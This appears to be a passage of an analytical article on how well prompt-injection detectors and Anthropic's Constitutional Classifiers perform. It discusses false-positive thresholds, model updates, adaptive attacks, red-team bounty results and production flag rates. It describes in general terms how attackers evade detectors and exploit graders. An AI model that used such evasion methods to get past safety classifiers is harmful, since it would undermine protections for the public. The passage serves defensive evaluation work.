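| Instructions | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a safe or unsafe verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
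| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The analyst version reached 93% detection but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails. These are four operating points, and a higher detection rate alone doesn't make one better than another. If the basic version's scores followed bell curves of equal width, loosening its threshold until it had 18.9% false positives would raise its detection to about 54%. Only the rise from 54% to 93% would come from better discrimination.

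Naming the threat is clearly better than the basic request, because it gave more detections and fewer false alarms. Of the last two versions, the one with examples is better when false alarms must be rare, and the analyst version is better when the operator can tolerate many. If the operator ignored about four in five of the analyst version's flags at random, its false positive rate would fall to 3.5%, but its detection rate would fall to 17%, far below the 46% achieved with examples. If the operator also flagged, at random, 16% of the prompts that the version with examples had passed, that version's false positive rate would rise to 18.9%, but its detection rate would rise only to 55%.

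Fomin treats each version as a fixed operating point because the model only answered "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who can see the model's token probabilities can set a threshold on them instead. Liu did this with two small general-purpose models, which caught 57% and 55% of the injections in AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Matching the false-positive rates

To compare two guardrails fairly, a tester runs the same harmless prompts through both and sets their thresholds so that they flag the same share. If one gives only a fixed verdict, the tester adjusts the other's threshold to match. Fomin did this for the probe and Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, and the result reversed.

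| Guardrail | False positives | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8% | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| Probe, matched threshold | 0.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% |

The paper's introduction states that the probe outperforms Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched rates, but these figures contradict that. At a matched rate of 3.0%, the probe does catch more indirect injections than Llama Guard (60.4% against 27.4%), but Llama Guard catches far more plain harmful requests (97.4% against 63.9%). The probe was never trained on the dataset it was tested on, whereas Meta may have trained its guardrails on some of these datasets, which would give the guardrails an advantage.

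In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) adjust their detector to match each competitor's published false-positive rate. This is better than ignoring differences in false-positive rates, but the comparison is still uneven if the published rate was measured on easier or harder harmless prompts than the ones they used.

Even at a matched rate, a ranking may apply to only one benchmark. Across Liu's fifteen detectors, Kendall's tau between the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With only fifteen detectors, a moderate relationship could have been missed, but the individual reversals are too large to dismiss. For instance, Prismor caught 72% of injections on AgentDojo and 15% on another agent benchmark. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that no type of detector came first in every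 test.

False-positive rates carried over better between Liu's two agent benchmarks, with a tau of 0.67. An operator can also measure them without any attacks by replaying the agent's ordinary tool calls. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo. Because one flag is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

### Thresholds set before the attacks changed

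Biswas tested how three released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, perform when an operator sets a threshold once and does not change it. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a collection of direct injections, then tested the detectors on other attacks and the harmless text that accompanied them. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the false-positive rate.

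| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Instructions hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 69% / 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 69% / 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 84% / 1% | 8% / 20% | 97% / 3% |

All three classifiers missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set the threshold, so changing the attacks explains only part of the poor detection. Jailbreaks were easier to catch than the hidden instructions. These were hard to detect partly because they contained nothing harmful and only changed how the model responded, for example by making it answer in another language.

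ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents but only 31% of those with a hidden instruction. This is worse than flagging at random, and changing the threshold cannot fix it. Resetting the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the harmless documents raised the share of attacks it missed from 69% to 96%.

Biswas contrasts this with a Qwen model used as a guardrail. It missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions with almost no false positives, although its AUROC was 0.909. Biswas concludes that the only problem was a badly set threshold. That may be right, but a high AUROC doesn't establish it, as the jailbreak detectors in the previous section showed.

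Biswas also ran 210 injections on a live model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The results can be used to check the assumption that an attack's success is unrelated to whether a detector misses it. About 41% of the injections worked, and ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of all 210. Under that assumption, about 28% would both work and escape detection, which is close to the measured 26%. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the expected share was 23% and the measured share was 25%.

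### The same probe after a model update

A probe's scores can also change while the prompts stay the same, because the probe reads the internal state of a model that its developer may update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim kept the probe and its 1% threshold fixed and replaced the underlying model. They tested 18 main cases, each combining a model update with a dataset.

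In the worst case, the change from Mistral 7B's base version to its instruction-following version raised false positives from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection from 40% to 79%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. The first section's example shows how both rates can rise while AUROC barely changes. Adding 0.25 to each of the seven scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC the same, but at the threshold of 0.5 the detector flags all three attacks instead of two, and two of the four ordinary inputs instead of one.

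An update can also make a guardrail too permissive. Between two later versions of Mistral, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

False positives at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the study's first phase. In the second phase, they doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The second phase is probably closer to ordinary use because it gave instruction-following models their prompts in the proper chat format, while the first phase used raw text. The 15.12% figure comes from the first phase, so it shows how badly a fixed threshold can fail but isn't a typical result. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

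To correct the false-positive rate after an update, the operator runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chooses a new threshold from their scores. This requires no new labels. In all nine first-phase cases, the new threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral case, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% with the new threshold.

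The stored prompts must also be free of attacks. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so much that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Using unfiltered user traffic instead is therefore risky.

### Held-out datasets and adaptive attackers

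Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt, as Fomin acknowledges, because nobody designed the test attacks to defeat the detector. A poor result is still informative, because attackers can look for whatever the detector catches least often. Fomin's probe caught an average of 73% of prompts across the six entirely malicious datasets when each was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench.

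A good result gives much less assurance, because an attacker isn't limited to the kinds of attack in the datasets. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares AgentDojo's fixed attacks with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. On Qwen3 4B, the success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with the fixed attacks to 41.8% with the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks allowed repeated attempts, which may explain some of the increase.

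PIGuard was among the strongest defences against the fixed attacks in that study, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against those strongest defences. Liu found that PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections, probably because of the threshold used. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches nearly three quarters of the injections but wrongly flags a fifth of harmless outputs.

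Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that their adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested, including several used together, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A detector that withstands altered attacks may still fail to recognise new kinds, as *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found for detectors of network intrusions, so the two properties need separate tests. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes separately on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and adaptive attacks, and found that existing designs had particular difficulty with long prompts.

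Evading the detector can also make an attack less effective. When Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections to lower their detection scores, the share that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed rose from 59% to 99%, but the share that worked on the target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. If success and evasion were again unrelated before the rewriting, about 23% of the originals both worked and escaped detection, compared with 15.4% of the rewrites, so the rewriting made the attacks less dangerous overall. Biswas selected the rewrites only for their low detection scores, whereas a human attacker can also see whether the model's answer is useful and keep the versions that both escape detection and work.

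## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a guardrail under human attack and in production

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues put much more effort into attacks tailored to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

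Developers can test a guardrail against adaptive attackers by paying people to break it. Anthropic has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has also published how often the classifiers flag ordinary traffic.

The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's output as it was generated. Both were trained on text that language models had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution". The second generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. To save compute, the researchers then added a lighter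 first stage that decides which exchanges to send to the main classifier.

### What the fixed tests found

The first generation of classifiers did well against fixed attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Some of these attacks targeted classifiers, but none could adapt after a failure.

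Sharma and colleagues also reran a tenth of the prompts that human testers had written, and the success rate with both classifiers was 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The baseline for the 0.5% is therefore about 16%, not 100%.

Reusing old attacks also tends to favour a new classifier. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tested two systems on successful attacks from its earlier bounty programme. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing blocked 93.1% of them, and the system about to be released blocked 98.3%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the newer system, so its higher score doesn't show that it would be harder to break.

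### Scoring an answer against an unguarded model

In the human tests, participants received a list of forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of them. The first test had ten questions and the later ones had eight.

An automated grader scored testers' answers against a rubric for each question. To write each rubric, a language model listed the details that several answers from a model without safeguards had in common. The grader counted how many of those details appeared in a tester's answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

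In the 2025 test, 183 active participants submitted 113 reports. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, and none passed on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. They found that the participants with the best reports mostly exploited the grader, either by asking a more innocent version of the question or by getting very long answers that happened to include items on the rubric.

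A pass mark also affects how hard people try. In a public demo in February 2025, passing answers to the fifth question averaged 5.1 points, just above the pass mark of 5, while the unguarded model averaged 8.6. Anthropic's safeguards report attributes such gaps largely to testers moving on as soon as they passed, so the scores don't show how much detail a determined attacker could have obtained. The report describes the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the unguarded model averaged 4.4, below the 4.8 average for passing answers.

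The number of successes in the demo depends on what counts as a success. Four participants passed all eight questions, but Anthropic judged only one of their strategies to be universal. Two more participants passed seven. The demo had more than 300,000 chats, so the rate is about 0.003 successes per thousand chats if only the universal jailbreak counts, and about 0.02 if all six participants who passed more than five questions count.

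### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in 1.7 million queries

Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that succeed on more than five of the eight questions. They divide this count by the number of queries testers sent. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
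| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

These rates measure how often searching turns up a vulnerability. They differ from attack success rates, which measure how often a query gets a harmful answer. A vulnerability here is a whole strategy that may have taken thousands of queries to develop and that, once found, works on most of the questions.

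The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The exact limits are the expected counts at which a result as high, or as low, as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. For one discovery, the lower limit L and upper limit U satisfy

$$1-e^{-L}=0.025,\qquad e^{-U}(1+U)=0.025$$

which gives L = 0.025 and U = 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the last row.

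The production system has the lowest rate, but the evidence that it is harder to break than the last generation is weak. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22.2% of their combined queries. If both had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of being in the production system. The chance that it would have at most one of the 14 is

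$$0.778^{14}+14\times0.222\times0.778^{13}\approx0.15$$

This one-sided p-value is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The production system's true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% of the previous generation's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

The three newer systems all use exchange classifiers. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and combining them lowers the one-sided p-value against the last generation to about 0.045. This is some evidence that reading the input and output together helps, although the choice to combine the systems came after the results. If the true rates were 0.019 and 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a test would need about a million queries per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level.

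### Why the intervals are too narrow

Queries are clustered by person. Someone who finds one weakness may turn it into several reports, and one very skilled participant can change the result for a whole system. Suppose five people had each found about the same number of the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system. Treating the people, rather than the vulnerabilities, as independent events would widen the system's interval from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.006–0.044.

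The test also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, as practice. It raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and stopped deducting queries from testers' credits. Practice and better rewards probably make testers more successful per query, but ending the deductions may encourage them to send more speculative queries, which would lower the rate even if the guardrail were no stronger.

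The new questions could matter a great deal, because in the 2025 test the hardest question had four passing reports and the easiest had more than 30.

The guarded model also changed. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That may be right, but a newer model could refuse more requests by itself, or be better at understanding requests disguised in complicated ways.

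The two-stage and production systems had the same revised rules, so their comparison is cleaner. But if they were equally robust, a five-to-one split in vulnerabilities, or one even more favourable to the production system, would still happen about half the time.

Even the number of queries depends partly on the classifier. To exclude people who were using their free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The denominator would therefore omit queries from a tester who rarely triggered the classifier.

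### Hours to discovery and discoveries per query

The person who found the production system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. All testers together, including those who failed, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system.

Averaging the time taken by successful attackers alone makes a system look easier to break than it is, because it ignores people who worked for 100 hours and found nothing. In the public demo, the four people who passed every question took an average of 50 hours, but participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 925 for each person who finished. A better analysis would include the hours of people who didn't succeed, as medical researchers include data from patients who haven't recovered by the end of a trial.

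The number of discoveries per query indicates how much activity an operator might see before an attack works. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries gives a monitoring team many more chances to notice the attack than one who needs 100, even if both take 30 hours.

The two measures can also rank systems differently. The exchange and two-stage systems had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per query, but Cunningham and colleagues report a shorter average discovery time, 33 hours, for the two-stage system.

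They also point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. This is weak evidence, because the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, compared with 30 hours for a single discovery.

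No tester found a universal jailbreak in the production system during those 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 580 hours. At that upper limit, a hundred people working six hours each would find about one on average.

The result also depends on who tests the system and what help they get. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although paid testers had found none. Anthropic has given government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them find vulnerabilities faster. A discovery rate measured with that access would reflect easier conditions for the attacker.

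In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it has averaged more than 100 active bounty testers a month since May 2025. The company learned of jailbreaks from them and from outside testers, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak in that period.

A count also treats all high-risk vulnerabilities as equally serious. In 2026, Anthropic proposed grading each cybersecurity jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These grades would distinguish a narrow trick from a reusable strategy, but they rely more on judgement than a count does.

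### Testing in the background of live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system as a shadow deployment to measure how often it would interrupt ordinary users, which tests with human attackers can't show. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the classifiers scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers.

This avoids having to choose harmless test prompts, because the sample is real traffic. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

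A shadow test can't show how people react to being blocked. In live use, a user might rephrase a harmless question and trigger the classifier again, and an attacker might disguise the request differently or give up. The flag rate could therefore change when the system starts blocking, even if the classifier and threshold stay the same.

### Is 0.05% lower than 0.38%?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the change from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% an 87% drop. The seven rates from ordinary traffic in the two papers don't all measure the same thing.

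| System | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, the one people attacked | about 44% | Share of traffic refused |
| 2025 improved version, same subjects | about 1.74% | False positives on production traffic |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Increase in refusals over the unguarded system |
| Last generation, as tested in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Refusals in the first week of live use |
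| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Refusals in the first week of live use |
| Two-stage | 0.036% | Refusals in the first week of live use |
| Production | 0.050% | Flags during a month in the background |

The system in the first row withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers in 2025, but it refused almost half of all traffic, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractical. They measured the 0.38% on a different system, which covered fewer subjects and which those testers never attacked.

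The 0.38% increase in refusals is also imprecise. It represents 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's 2025 post describes it as not statistically significant. The same data are compatible with a true increase of 0.05%.

The two rates may also use different units. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, an eight-query conversation would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one flag. The difference in units could therefore explain the whole gap if the sampled conversations were that long and a single refusal was enough for a conversation to count.

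The 0.073% rate for the last-generation system in the 2026 paper is a better baseline. The production system's rate is about 32% lower than that, not 87%, but higher than the rates for the exchange and two-stage systems. These comparisons are still rough, because the live figures come from launch weeks, when usage may be unusual, and the systems guarded different models.

The production system's clearest advantage is that it needs 3.5% as much computing power as the last-generation system, compared with 27.8% for the two-stage system and 150% for the exchange classifier.

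### How many flags are right

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports a flag rate on all traffic, including any real attacks. The precision of those flags depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks. Ten million exchanges would then include 100 attacks. If the guardrail flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, it would flag 5,000. Of those, only 95 (about 2%) would be attacks, and the other 4,905 would be harmless.

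Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share of attacks, and the flag rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. The table below holds the flag rate fixed at 0.05% and the true-positive rate at 95%.

| Attacks in the traffic | False-positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.050% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 19% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.012% | 76% |

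When attacks are very rare, the flag rate and the false-positive rate are almost equal, so Anthropic's wording would be nearly correct, but precision would be very low. The guardrail could still be a good one, because a false alarm may block one harmless answer, while a missed attack could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic could estimate precision by having experts label a random sample of flagged exchanges. If 8 of 400 were real attacks, the 95% Wilson interval would be 1.0% to 3.9%. Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. In the example above, only five of the 9,995,000 exchanges that passed would be attacks, so an expert would have to read about two million to find one. Estimates of the true-positive rate therefore must come from test attacks, which may differ from the attacks in real traffic.

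The average also doesn't show large differences between users. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes an experiment in which retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If one exchange in 1,000 were such a question and a guardrail flagged a fifth of them, these would add only 0.02 percentage points to its overall flag rate, but biologists would find the system very frustrating.

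Even a detector that appears accurate can raise mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a newer monitoring system in which Claude assesses its own conversations. These assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If both figures held against true labels, 44% of flags would be correct when one conversation in 100 was harmful, but fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct when one conversation in 100,000 was harmful. The flags lead to further review and don't block the answer, so false alarms disrupt users less.

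A flag rate describes only the traffic that the guardrail screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled blocking and logging for about 50,000 people working through outside vendors. Their exchanges couldn't produce any flags, whatever they contained.

The 0.05% figure doesn't describe Anthropic's later models either. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more harmless requests than before. Soon after the release, the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question later got a normal answer.
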